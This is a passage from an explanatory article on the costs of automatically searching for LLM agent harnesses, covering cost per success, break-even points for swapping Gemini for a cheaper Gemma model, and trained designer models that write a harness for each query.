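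The results are more favourable when measured by cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Eight of the 11 improved agents were cheaper by this measure than their starting harness. For one banking agent, the cost of an attempt rose from 78 to 82 cents, but the success rate rose from 27.4% to 32.6%, so the cost per success fell from $2.84 to $2.51. These figures exclude the cost of the searches, and each combination of method, harness and benchmark had only one search.

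Asking a search for cheaper agents may not produce them. Tsui and colleagues told their coding agents to keep any rise in running cost small, but the new agents cost more to run than the originals on three of the five benchmarks. Devoting the second half of a search to cutting costs didn't make the agents cheaper on average. Another option is to build cost into the selection rule, as *ParetoSaddler* (2026) does by scoring each harness on both quality and token cost. It can optimise one within a limit on the other, or return several harnesses with different trade-offs for the user to choose from.

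### Replacing a large model with a small one

The largest savings come from using a better harness to replace an expensive model with a cheap one. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a generic harness averaged 89.7% on seven business tasks at $1.74 per run. Gemma 4 26B with the same harness cost 4 cents per run but averaged only 31.4%. With the harnesses that the search found, Gemma averaged 80.2% at 7 cents, or 89% of Gemini's accuracy at 4% of its cost.

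According to the paper, this saving repays a $20 search after 13 runs on average. But that counts only one of the three searches behind each result, so the full cost was $60 and the average break-even point is about 36 runs. It also varies widely between tasks:

| Task | Gemini, generic harness | Gemma, new harness | Runs to recover $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock alerts | 86.7%, $5.79 | 58.9%, $0.09 | 11 |
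| Website management | 76.7%, $2.01 | 45.6%, $0.17 | 33 |
| Sensor anomalies | 98.9%, $1.45 | 99.4%, $0.03 | 42 |
| Budget approval | 97.3%, $0.22 | 98.3%, $0.02 | 297 |

These break-even points are based only on running costs and don't account for Gemma's extra mistakes. On average, Gemma saves $1.66 per run but gives 9.5 fewer correct answers per 100 runs, so Gemini is the better choice if a correct answer is worth more than about $17.50. In website management, that threshold is about $6. On sensor anomalies and budget approval, Gemma was at least as accurate as Gemini, so it is the better choice no matter how much a correct answer is worth. When correct answers are worth more, there is more reason to pay for an expensive search for a more accurate agent and less reason to save money with a model that makes more mistakes.

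The comparison would be fairer if Gemini had also received a new harness. The simpler tools that helped Gemma on the anomaly task might have made Gemini cheaper too. Even so, a harness would have to cut Gemini's average cost by about 96% to match Gemma's.

### Training a model to write the designs

Each of these searches produces one harness for one kind of task, and a new kind usually needs another search. MAS-GPT, ScoreFlow and FlowReasoner instead train a model to write a new design for each query. El and colleagues describe MAS-GPT and ScoreFlow as meta agents of this type. Training changes the model's prior so that a good design is likely on the first try. ScoreFlow does this through score-based preference optimization, which makes the model more likely to produce the outputs that scored higher.

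The cost of trying and scoring many designs then falls mostly in training. Let T be the cost of training the designer, including the tests that supply its training data, and g the cost of writing one design. If searched and trained designs are equally good and cost the same to run, the trained designer is cheaper for n queries spread over B kinds of task when

T + n·g < B·S

Suppose training a designer costs $5,000, each design it writes costs 0.2 cents, and a search costs $300. With ten kinds of task, separate searches cost $3,000, so the trained designer is never cheaper. With 20 kinds, they cost $6,000, and the trained designer is cheaper for up to 500,000 queries. Beyond that, the cost of writing a new design for every query outweighs the saving, unless those designs are also better or cheaper to run.

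A separate design for each query can be cheaper to run because easy questions can get a simple agent. *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026) measured this with two methods, SHIFT-value and SHIFT-search, which use prediction to build a harness for each query. On school maths and short programming problems, SHIFT-value answered almost every query with one or two agents and used about a tenth as many tokens as SHIFT-search. On spreadsheets and GAIA's general-assistant questions, SHIFT-value built harnesses with four or more agents. SHIFT-search used fewer tokens than a greedy method of building harnesses, on average 46% fewer on OfficeQA and 41% fewer on GAIA.

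These savings are measured against other ways of building a harness for each query, so they don't show how much a company would save by replacing one fixed harness. El and colleagues' break-even result doesn't show this either, because it covers only meta agents that repeatedly propose and test designs.
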